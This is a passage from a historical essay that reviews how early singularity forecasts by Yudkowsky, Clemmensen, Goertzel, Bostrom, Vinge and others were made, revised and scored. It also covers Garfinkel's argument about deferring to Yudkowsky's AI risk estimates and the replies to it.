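Yudkowsky's last reason in 2001 was that he had changed the question. He had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever receiving a cent from Social Security, the American state pension, and had started asking when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. The pension question calls for the latest plausible date, while planning a project calls for an early one. The same beliefs can give 2025 in answer to the first question and 2008 in answer to the second, so this reason, too, is no evidence that superintelligence was any nearer. A list member named Hibbert, whom Samantha Atkins quoted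 in her reply, found some of Yudkowsky's reasoning speculative and optimistic, but had trouble debating it because the date might be a cautious deadline for personal projects.

Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing individual molecules, had advanced much faster than he expected. Cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the singularity idea had also moved faster than he expected, though to a lesser extent. Nanotechnology could bring the singularity closer by supplying far better computers, and his illustration with the year 2035 had left it out, so including it was a reasonable correction. But he also thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, which gave him another motive for an early date.

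### The race against nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* sets out this motive at length. Members of a mailing list for singularitarians first heard of the plan in September 1999, under the name "Creating the Singularity", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the finished version to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010 if work started soon. In the plan itself, he wrote that 2005 would be preferable and that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for introducing AI before more destructive technologies.

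Yudkowsky worked out the deadline using what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace, nobody intervened, and no other technology on his list arrived first and sped it up. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040.

Yudkowsky based his nanotechnology estimate on Drexler, whom Wired had quoted in 1995 as predicting it for 2015. Adjusting for events since then, he gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with the halfway point in 2012. He then moved the halfway point to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments. Elsewhere in the plan he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked like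 2005, which he called "not impossible" but "damned tenuous".

He expected the invention to lead quickly to nuclear war, war with nanotechnological weapons, or something worse. Powerful organisations would race to develop its military applications and immediately use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nanotechnological weapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. He projected that the world would be destroyed if nobody intervened, and he thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to prevent this.

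The target of 2010 follows from these premises. If nanotechnology would arrive in 2010 and AI in 2020, somebody had to speed AI up by at least ten years. Yudkowsky thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, but he considered the thirty-year gap for uploading hopeless. He acknowledged that he did not explain where his CRNS figures came from.

The argument does not show that anyone could build a seed AI in ten years. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would sustain it for at least three years. He expected the Institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, and admitted that this might not be enough to reach the singularity by 2005 or 2010. In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted people to have survival stations in space ready, along with a design for a "brute-force"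 seed AI that would run on the vastly faster computers nanotechnology would make possible.

Under this kind of plan, if Drexler's nanotechnology looked likely to arrive two years sooner, the AI had to be ready two years sooner, even if nobody had made any progress on it. A reader who took 2010 for a forecast rather than a deadline would have wrongly concluded that Yudkowsky thought superintelligence was getting easier.

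### Targets and forecasts

Yudkowsky repeatedly distinguished predicting a date from setting a target. In June 1999 he wrote that a futurist "sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". When a list member asked that September where his figure of 2020 came from, he said it was how long AI researchers would need "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things. He wanted it done by 2005. In another statement from these years he said that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur but had a target date. He thought he had a reasonable chance of reaching 2005 with a hundred million dollars a year, and said the Institute would like to finish in about 2008.

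*>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, October 1999) gave the most detailed of the early dates, in a "hoped-for timeline" where a seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. The owners of the world's computers by then donate their spare processing time to a charity on the eighth of each month, and it is the Singularity Institute's turn. At nine in the morning the AI begins to rewrite itself wholesale. By ten it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, by eleven its microscopic machines are multiplying unseen in the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the singularity happens everywhere, before anyone has time to panic.

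A hundred months from October 1999 end in February 2008, so the year probably came from the thread's title. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing much would happen from 1999 to 2007. When another member teased him about this, he explained that he meant no technological development large enough to disturb the world order, which rules out an early arrival of nanotechnology. Less than three months later he had dropped a central part of the scenario. The published plan no longer had the final program running across the internet, mainly because that would have attracted public protest and regulation.

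Some of Yudkowsky's statements about dates were forecasts rather than targets, and readers were entitled to hold him to them. In October 2001 he described his estimate as a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020, provided that there was no nuclear war or comparable disaster. The next day he wrote that the years from 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability and that expecting a singularity in 2050 was absurd. When Eugene Leitl remarked that people who choose 2040 or 2050 can easily avoid looking foolish, Yudkowsky answered that he accepted the risk of public embarrassment: "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong."

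The expected date and the target date were still connected, because Yudkowsky intended to build the superintelligence he was forecasting. He specified that his curve applied to a world with a Singularity Institute in it. As the Institute became real, his forecast for that world moved towards the year in which he wanted to finish the project.

### Did the range end in 2020 or 2025?

List members soon disagreed about what Yudkowsky had said. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) told him that a search of the archives showed that in January 2001 Yudkowsky had placed the singularity between 2008 and 2025. Yudkowsky did not remember this but accepted Smigrodzki's account, and said his range was now 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

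Smigrodzki was almost certainly mistaken that the range ended in 2025. On 17 January 2001 Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that the range "still goes up to 2020", and that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". Smigrodzki had probably found the list of changed opinions, which recorded a move "from 2025 to 2008", and read the two dates as the ends of a range. In October 2001 the year 2025 reappears as an upper end, but only for a world without "an organized drive for the Singularity". The range for the world Yudkowsky expected to live in ended in 2020 throughout.

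His statements in order are:

| Date of statement | What Yudkowsky gave | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 2008 most probable, 2025 at the latest | Forecast date and outer limit |
| 1998 | 2005 | Target date |
| September 1999 | 2020 without him, 2005 if he had his way | Forecast date and target date |
| October 1999 | January 2008 | Hoped-for scenario |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target date |
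| January 2001 | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Forecast date |
| October 2001 | Peak at 2008 to 2010, range 2005 to 2020 | Forecast date and window |
| January 2002 | 2008 to 2015 more likely, range 2005 to 2020 | Forecast dates and window |

His forecasts moved earlier, from 2021 and 2025 in his early estimates to 2008, but the dates he aimed for moved later. In 1998 his target was 2005, and in the plan it was 2010, though he still hoped for 2005.

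### Clemmensen's claim that everyone was moving closer

On 25 January 2002 Clemmensen generalised from cases like this one. As far as he could tell, everybody else who had changed a prediction had chosen an earlier date, so the predictions were getting closer to his own, 2006. He had noticed a similar drift in October 2001, when he wrote that most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050, but that he had the sense newer ones fell between 2015 and 2020.

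This was partly true. Apart from Yudkowsky's, the clearest support is Bostrom's remark in 2000 that hardware was advancing faster than his schedule. But Moravec is a counterexample from well before 2002. His date for supercomputers had moved later, from about 2000 to before 2010, and his date for $1,000 machines had moved from 2030 to about 2038. The second shift is less certain, because the 2038 date was for competence, which requires more than computing power.

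Clemmensen's rule also leaves out everyone who didn't change their date. Vinge's 1998 replies contained no new date, and Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept his range of 2005 to 2030. Clemmensen also didn't count people whose first guess was late and stayed late, such as the list member Spike Jones, who in October 2001 expected to wait about fifty more years.

Even a real drift toward earlier dates would have been weak evidence for 2006. The people revising their dates read the same mailing list and watched the same computers getting faster, so their revisions were not independent. Yudkowsky's reasons for revising his date included a private design and a change in the question he was asking, and neither gave anyone else grounds to expect the event sooner.

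Clemmensen had two further arguments, and both made his date hard to test in advance. If exponential growth drives the singularity, he wrote, most people will not find the data convincing until it has almost arrived. If it comes instead as a sudden "phase change", a single breakthrough by one person or a small group could cause it without warning, and the breakthrough needed gets smaller as the world's computing capacity grows. On either view, one should expect to see little sign of the singularity in 2002, whether it was four years away or forty. He concluded that 2006 was a guess, though "not completely ridiculous".

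Estimates may already have stopped moving towards Clemmensen's date by the time he wrote. Yudkowsky's most likely year was 2008 in January 2001, and his peak was 2008 to 2010 in October. Three days before Clemmensen wrote, Yudkowsky gave 2008 to 2015 as the more likely range.

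## What happened when the earliest dates passed?

The earliest dates all passed without a superintelligence, including 2005, 2006, 2008, 2010, 2016 (the year Goertzel had been counting down to) and 2020 (the end of Yudkowsky's range). Some of these years were targets rather than forecasts, so not every missed date was a failed prediction.

### Clemmensen's decade

Clemmensen's ten years ended in May 2006, or at the end of that year by his later wording. He could hardly have argued that the singularity had happened unnoticed. In the 1996 paper that Broderick saved, Clemmensen allowed that the new entity might hide at first, but he thought the transition would take several weeks and that soon afterwards the entity could achieve anything consistent with the laws of physics.

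Clemmensen had called 2006 an arbitrary choice, which excuses the missed date but not his assumption that only ordinary programming was still needed. By January 2002 he thought even less was needed, because he no longer believed the project required new peripherals. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers became about a hundred times faster over the decade, and software companies had good commercial reasons to build the tools he described. If he had been right about what was needed, ten years would probably have been enough.

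When Clemmensen rejoined the Extropians list in July 2001, he repeated his forecast but added that he had told Broderick to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead. By that rule, nobody should have taken his date seriously before 2005, and he would have had to repeat it then for it to count. In January 2002 he still believed he was right. It is unclear whether he repeated the forecast in 2005 or ever conceded that he had been wrong.

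In May 2006, the month the decade ended, members of the SL4 mailing list did discuss bad predictions. Bob Seidensticker complained that the public believed many irresponsible ones and asked whether the list should warn people. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't fix popular futurism and had more important things to do.

### The Singularity Institute's targets

When 2010, the last of its early target dates, passed, the Institute was ten years old and had not built a seed AI. Most of its early technical output was written documents. In May 2000, two months before the founding, Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", for a gathering, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A later version described itself as the first serious attempt to design an AI that could become smarter than a person.

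*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, reviews what followed. Garfinkel quoted the 2001 documentation of Flare, a programming language the Institute had commissioned for its AI project. Its developers expected to solve problems in Flare that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. Yudkowsky then wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long paper on how a general mind might be put together. By 2005 at the latest, he was telling potential recruits that he had a considerably deeper theory than the published one. He thought this theory would save time and might let the project manage with fewer people, if they were brilliant.

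Garfinkel thought this work had not proved clearly useful for AI, but he admitted that he had only skimmed one of the papers and had not properly read the other. His main evidence was that he knew of no promising later research that built on them. That is weak evidence about the quality of the ideas, but it is enough to show that the targets were missed, since a working theory of seed AI should have produced at least a prototype.

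In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute began the list of its key achievements with publications on AI risk and Friendly AI, its founder Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are designed to make it benefit people. The publications included a paper on the basic drives that AI systems would tend to have and another on how an agent should make decisions. The Institute now described itself as an organisation that researched the risks of AI and planned for good results from it. The list did not mention that Yudkowsky had once hoped to finish a superintelligence by 2005, 2008 or 2010.

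No one seems to have announced that the targets had lapsed. Garfinkel had read many of the old papers, blog posts and list discussions, and as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. He added that he had not read everything Yudkowsky wrote.

### The nanotechnology that did not arrive

Yudkowsky set a 2010 target because he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Neither had arrived by 2010, so missing the target did not cause the harm he had feared.

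Garfinkel quoted the 1999 version of "Staring into the Singularity" to show why Yudkowsky had expected it so soon. Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and they could place single atoms with a fine probe. They had also recently used such probes to form chemical bonds. Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest material people could manipulate, which would reach the size of an atom in about 2035, but he thought these experiments were already ahead of it. He believed Drexler was now saying 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010".

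He also argued that very little was missing. He wrote that with a time machine, 100 kilobytes of information from the future could describe a protein that would build a device to give people nanotechnology overnight. Even if that is true, the length of an answer has almost no bearing on how long it takes to find. A safe's combination has only a few digits but can take a long time to guess. Clemmensen had made a similar mistake when he judged how close the singularity was by how few parts were missing.

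Yudkowsky's forecasts can also be scored as probabilities. In 2000 he gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. In October 2001 he put 90 per cent of the probability of a singularity between 2005 and 2020. Neither arrived in those years. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss on a 95 per cent forecast one time in twenty and on a 90 per cent forecast one time in ten. If the two forecasts were independent, such a forecaster would miss both one time in 200. They were not independent, because Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology could speed up AI by supplying better computers, but the chance of missing both still could not be higher than one in twenty.

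### Goertzel's ten years

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He changed the title to nine years for the 2007 Singularity Summit, a public conference on the subject, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. At the 2009 summit he said that he had seven years left, The New Atlantis (2009) reported. All three counts end in 2016, so he kept the same date for at least three years. The New Atlantis blogger also noted his caveat that it would take ten years "if we really tried". Goertzel ended the 2009 talk by saying that the work needed money and C++ programmers.

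A commenter on a blog post by Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, quoted Goertzel as saying that $5 million was a fair estimate of the cost to "create Singularity" by developing his company's existing system, Novamente. Another commenter under Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), who took superintelligence seriously, called such statements ridiculous and considered them "self-deception, salesmanship, or both", especially after the failure of Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind. The commenter also said Goertzel had been visibly miscalibrated for years.

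In the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira suggested to Goertzel that he had been about a decade early on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel replied that he had given several talks at that time called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that "the species certainly didn't" try. He said the people who controlled the resources began to try only when ChatGPT impressed them, and that very large companies were now working on AGI while governments made policies for it.

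Goertzel is right that he stated a condition, and Shapira gave him a point for it. But the condition seems to have changed. In the 2000s, trying meant giving his own project a few million dollars and some programmers, while by 2026 it meant an effort by the whole species. If $5 million had been enough, one rich supporter could have met the condition without waiting for governments or trillion-dollar companies. He also recalls a more modest claim than the one in the titles from 2006 and 2007, because human-level AGI is only a step towards a singularity, though he may have used both titles.

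The original claim can no longer be tested, because nobody can rerun the decade from 2006 with more money. Goertzel's version of events, however, allows a later test. If humanity began trying at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the ten years will end in late 2032.

That falls at the end of the range he gives now. Felton (2024), in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*, reported that he thought superintelligence could arrive by that year. In the 2026 interview, he predicted human-level AGI in 2029 but said it might come as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. He expected the AGI to become significantly superhuman six to twelve months later, mostly by rewriting its own software, and to be far beyond people after another year or two. He did not expect it to take as little as a week, because an AGI might be cautious about changing its own machinery.

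Goertzel also told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 when Kurzweil's book came out. If he remembers correctly, he had two dates in 2006, one for the normal pace of research and an earlier one for a determined effort. In that case, the passing of 2016 did not refute any forecast of his, but audiences who heard "ten years" heard only the more optimistic date. Yudkowsky also had two dates in 1999, when he expected AI in 2020 without him and wanted it by 2005.

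### Bukatin marks his own forecast

In *Futurist Thought and Singularity* (2010), Michael Bukatin, who kept a personal page on Brandeis University's computer science site, recalled a "gut-feeling estimate" from about 1998 that technology would reach the level required for the singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. On 25 December 2010, as that period began, he decided to stick to his estimate. He also remarked that people tend to push their singularity dates later over time. In 2002, Clemmensen had thought he was seeing the opposite.

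Bukatin gave reasons that others could check. Small engineering teams had become much more productive because they could build systems from ready-made components in several programming languages. Free tools had opened machine learning to people outside a small group of experts, and mathematical software was improving quickly. He thought programmers could combine these advances to make software that wrote software, and that existing computers were powerful enough to run a general AI.

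On 5 May 2020 he added a note to the same page, writing, "Obviously, the singularity had not happened yet." He said that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, had transformed the field from about 2012. But there had been too little progress in program synthesis, where a computer writes programs, and in metalearning, where a system learns how to learn, and there were no artificial software engineers or researchers. In December 2022 he added that a second revolution had begun a few weeks after his previous note, with the language model GPT-3. He now saw reasonably decent program synthesis and thought the singularity might be "really, really close".

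This is a better way to handle a missed date, because Bukatin presented the old forecast alongside the result and named the part of his argument that had not worked out. He was still fairly generous to himself. His estimate was about when technology would reach the required level, which is hard to observe, and in 2020 he allowed that the necessary pieces might already exist and only need to be put together. He also did not offer a new range of years that could be checked.

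### Yudkowsky's disavowal

Yudkowsky disowned his early writing as a whole instead of going through his old dates one by one. On his home page he asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". He disowned the early work mainly because he had changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would work out for itself what is right.

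The disavowal covers his early dates but not all of the claims that followed:

| Year | What Yudkowsky had written | Does the disavowal cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Target of 2005 | Yes |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Yes |
| 2000 | Target of 2010 | Yes |
| October 2001 | Range of 2005 to 2020, peak at 2008 to 2010 | Yes |
| 2005 at the latest | A few brilliant people might be enough for the project | Unclear |
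| 2008 | A small team could set off an intelligence explosion | No |

He later described 2005 to 2020 as a range he would have given a few years earlier, so he seems to have moved away from it. But he did not explain in the disavowal what had been wrong with his dates, and readers who accepted the disavowal could still have believed in a singularity by 2020.

### Garfinkel's case for discounting him

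Garfinkel wrote most of his post after Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity" in 2022. By then, Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and he worried that people were accepting Yudkowsky's view because of who held it. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a lot of time on the subject.

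Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky was making a claim about AI similar to one he had made in 1999, when he confidently held the unusual belief that nanotechnology would soon wipe out humanity. That belief was wrong about the timing. Garfinkel regarded the nanotechnology forecast as a clear miss, along with the belief that a small team at the Institute had a substantial chance of building AGI by about 2010. He conceded that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he last updated the 1999 essay, but thought that people in their early twenties already show how they will think later.

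Three further examples were more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the development he thought likely as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group of programmers would have a few deep insights and use little computing power to write an AI able to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought the following decade was evidence against this, because progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky had argued partly from the fact that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel answered that even if a short program for a human-level mind exists, computing power might still be the main obstacle to finding it. The same objection could be made to Yudkowsky's 100 kilobytes of nanotechnology.

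Garfinkel also found the predicted jump in output extreme. In his summary, Yudkowsky had suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week once the AI had developed nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought the prediction would still be extreme at ten orders of magnitude. In the passage he quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky accepts such a figure only for the very end, after the AI has nanotechnology, and allows some number of years before the AI reaches its critical point.

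The other two disputed examples concern arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time had too many gaps to support such a figure. He also criticised Yudkowsky's use of theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. Finally, he faulted Yudkowsky for not explaining the earlier misses. He had seen the disavowal and the writing that went with it, but thought that writing explained only why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about misaligned AI, not why he had been wrong about nanotechnology or about how soon his team could succeed.

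Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something. The selection matters because almost anyone who makes many predictions will make some bad ones. But the two clear misses were among the main reasons for founding the Institute, and Yudkowsky had organised years of work around them.

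### The replies

In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought the post's conclusion was plainly wrong. He argued that people with cleaner records mostly had no record of big claims, and that for anyone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also thought its method would reward people who say little or repeat others' views, leaving everyone deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

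Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's confidence and then still giving his view of the world a lot of weight. He illustrated this with the value of an organisation whose usefulness depends on Yudkowsky being right about a few key claims. Yudkowsky thinks that 90 per cent likely, and Ngo and everyone else think it 10 per cent likely. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30 per cent of the weight gets:

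0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

This is only about twice the 0.1 that results from ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that the difference could be enormous. If doom from AI is 99.99 per cent certain, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, such work loses less than half its value. The value of that work therefore differs by a factor of more than 5,000 between the two estimates. Ngo responded that one should defer to whole worldviews and look for a compromise between the policies that follow from them, not copy their answers to single questions. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that reducing a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 still shifts a fifth of one's resources.

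Either approach requires someone to choose the weight, and past predictions are one of the few kinds of evidence for choosing it. Ngo preferred to judge people by how well their past recommendations would have worked out, with predictions as a rough guide to that. The early record would not obviously look better by that standard. The Institute's first recommendation was to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, before nanotechnology arrived, and Yudkowsky himself came to think that was a dangerous mistake.

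Garfinkel later posted a list of regrets, in which he accepted that he had not properly defended his claim about how much people should defer and wrote that he might drop the example about rational choice. He stood by the nanotechnology example, though one critic had compared using it to digging up somebody's silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers or people in their early twenties decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years working on it. He found this impressive in some ways, but thought it also showed a bias towards dramatic and confident predictions.

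### Does a disavowal cancel a record?

A writer's past predictions show how often he was right when he was confident, even if he later disavowed them. An old miss can matter less if he explains what went wrong and stops making the same mistake. Yudkowsky gave such an explanation for his views on the morality of superintelligence, but Garfinkel could not find one for his dates.

A forecast from 1999 should not count at full weight forever. If Yudkowsky had made only modest claims after 2003, we would now learn very little about him from the early misses. So the strength of Garfinkel's case depends mainly on the later examples, which his critics disputed most. These are harder to score because the events they concern have not happened yet. Garfinkel defended using old predictions because only they have had enough time to turn out right or wrong.

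Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and that people would then almost certainly use it to destroy the world. The first prediction was false, and the second could not be tested because the technology never came. His early record is therefore good evidence against trusting his dates, but much weaker evidence about whether he is right to fear a superintelligence once somebody has built one.

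## What became of the dates that fall between 2029 and 2045?

Some of the best-known dates are still in the future. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Vinge's range runs to 2030, and the "first third" of the century, which Bostrom wrote about in 1997, ends in 2033. Bostrom later explained that his claim was weaker than a reader might suppose. Vinge repeated 2030 as the end of his range for twenty-five years. Kurzweil kept both of his years but changed his description of what would happen in 2045.

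### Bostrom's postscripts

Bostrom added four postscripts to his paper between 1998 and 2008. They concern its two forecasts. The first was that hardware would reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. The second was a guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain by about 2012.

The postscript of October 1998 covered only hardware. The US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million IBM machine for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which would perform 10^13 operations a second in 2000. Bostrom judged this in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. He also welcomed a new way of stacking chips, because a shortage of connections between chips had held back hardware for neural networks.

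In August 2000 Bostrom wrote that hardware seemed to be advancing somewhat faster than expected. IBM was developing Blue Gene, a computer for studying how proteins fold, and expected it to exceed 10^15 operations a second in about 2005. Its power would come from using very many processors rather than much faster ones. Bostrom therefore proposed reading Moore's law as a statement about how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys. For estimating when superintelligence would arrive, he thought the computing power that, say, $100 million would buy mattered more than the speed of a single processor.

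By October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, ran at 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. That was about a quarter of the speed he had mentioned in 2000, but more than Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. The table compares these machines with the two growth rates in the 1997 paper, both starting from the fastest computer of December 1997.

| Date | Fastest computer, operations a second | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
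|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000, as expected in 1998 | 10^13 | 8.5 × 10^12 | 4.8 × 10^12 |
| Mid-2005, as expected in 2000 | Over 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| October 2005, actual | 2.6 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 5.6 × 10^13 |

The actual machine was nearly five times faster than the usual reading of Moore's law implied, and slightly slower than the optimistic reading implied. Speed doubled about every twelve and a half months over those eight years.

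Bostrom had much less to report about software. In 2000 he remarked that software progress was harder to quantify. In 2005 he wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years, although neuroscience was advancing quickly. In 2008 he saw somewhat more interest in artificial general intelligence but still no major breakthrough.

The 2005 postscript also reconsidered how much computing power the brain needs. Researchers had since reproduced the early stages of hearing, which scientists understand fairly well, and the computing power this took supported the low estimate of 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. But the Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons of the cortex in fine detail, in real time, on a machine performing 2.28 × 10^13 operations a second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that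 level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, two orders of magnitude above his original upper estimate.

His calculation seems to assume about ten billion neurons. With the 100 billion in his 1997 paper, the same method gives 2 × 10^20. Starting from Blue Gene/L, computers would reach the lower figure between 2022 and 2030 and the higher one between 2025 and 2035, depending on the doubling time. Bostrom regarded the Blue Brain figure as an upper bound, since a simulation that detailed would probably include much that intelligence does not require. But the figure shows how far the hardware date can move if nobody knows which details to leave out.

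### Was the last postscript a retreat?

Bostrom had said in his abstract that he would outline "the case for" believing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century. In March 2008 he wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that somebody could also outline a case against. Taking everything into account, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

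The 1997 paper partly supports him. He wrote that the hardware would likely exist within the first quarter of the twenty-first century. He was much more tentative about software, writing that it was "not implausible" that scientists would know the brain's principles in time. He called the fifteen years he allowed for this a wild guess.

An argument can also be good without making its conclusion probable. Suppose that superintelligence by 2033 required fast enough hardware, enough knowledge of the brain and a short step from human-level AI to something far better. If each had a three-in-four chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be:

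0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

These numbers are only an illustration, and Bostrom did not publish any of his own. But they show how someone could find each step of the 1997 paper plausible and still think the 2033 date unlikely.

The postscript can be read as a retreat, because most people who read an author's "case for believing" something will assume that he believes it. Bostrom let that impression stand for ten years, during which the hardware arrived and general AI did not, giving him a good reason to stress the uncertainty. He gave no probability in 1997, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the "less than 50 per cent" of 2008, which is itself vague because it covers both 49 per cent and 5 per cent. On balance, the postscript looks like a fair clarification of the text and a belated correction of the impression it gave.

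His hardware premise held up. Computers passed the lower figure in the period he gave. Discover reported a doubling every 14 months for the leading supercomputers, and at that rate they would have reached 10^17 in about 2016, also within his range.

The neuroscience premise failed, because by 2012 scientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules in a form that programmers could copy. Deep learning began to transform AI at about that time, but it relied on backpropagation, a method that adjusts the connections in an artificial network according to the size of its errors. Bostrom called backpropagation biologically unrealistic in 1997 and thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly to larger ones. He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed corrections it needs outside a few well-defined tasks. Developers of language models later avoided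 this problem by training networks to predict the next word of a text, because the text itself contains the right answer.

Bostrom correctly expected much from large networks that learn from experience, but he was wrong about where the learning rule would come from. He had allowed ten years for AI researchers to get access to the best machines. Counted from Blue Gene/L, that period ended only in 2015, so the lack of a breakthrough by 2008 was weaker evidence against his argument than it may have seemed at the time.

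### Vinge's range, from 1997 to 2018

Vinge changed his date less than any other writer in the group. In a 1997 interview with the artist Natasha Vita-More, he said that his estimates had not changed and that he would be surprised if the singularity came "before 2004 or after 2030". The 2004 was probably a slip, since the lower limit in his 1993 essay was 2005. Her husband, Max More, writes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge added that he considered the singularity only one of the more plausible scenarios, not a certainty.

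In the same interview Vinge said that a crash government programme would probably not help, because governments had sometimes spent large sums trying to force technology forward, with poor results. He also thought that laws against the singularity would be futile, since people who obeyed them would lose out to people who did not. Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's dates depended on how hard people tried, whereas Vinge's range assumed that thousands of independent researchers would carry on much as before.

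In 2004, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling mocked the singularity as an "end-of-history notion" that was showing its age, and pointed out that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible (Long Now Foundation, 2004). This did not count against Vinge, who had said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005, the start of his range. Sterling's better point was that progress was uneven. Computer networks had grown enormously, but water networks had not, and there was a shortage of water. Vinge could reply that his definition requires only a greater-than-human mind, which might exist long before water networks improved. But Sterling's example does count against the assumption that such a mind would transform everything else very quickly.

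Vinge kept looking for signs that he was wrong. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he listed the symptoms of a future in which software never catches up with hardware. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would not be good enough to support radical research on new hardware. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the same scenario under the heading "The Age of Failed Dreams", where one symptom was that writing software would remain the work of software engineers. He still thought the singularity was the most likely near-future outcome, short of a catastrophe.

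By July 2010, friends were asking Vernor Vinge, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" In his notes for a lecture at an AI conference, he answered that he still thought so, on his timetable of 2005 to 2030. His evidence was mainly that supercomputers had passed 10^15 operations a second, which kept them on the track Moravec had projected. He also thought that statistical methods and computer models had taken over the sciences. He named self-driving cars and machine translation as tests for the next few years. He wrote that if AI researchers fell short of what optimists had hoped for, the remaining problems would themselves be a revelation.

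In his notes, Vinge slightly changed the list of routes to the singularity that he had given in his 1993 essay. He no longer listed biological improvement of the human brain as a separate route, and he added "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through everyday objects and the whole system becomes intelligent. He considered the breadth of the list one of the strongest arguments for his forecast, since hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one route or another. More routes do make an early arrival more probable, but Digital Gaia also makes the forecast harder to check, because it would be much harder to tell that a network of sensors had become superhuman than that a single machine had.

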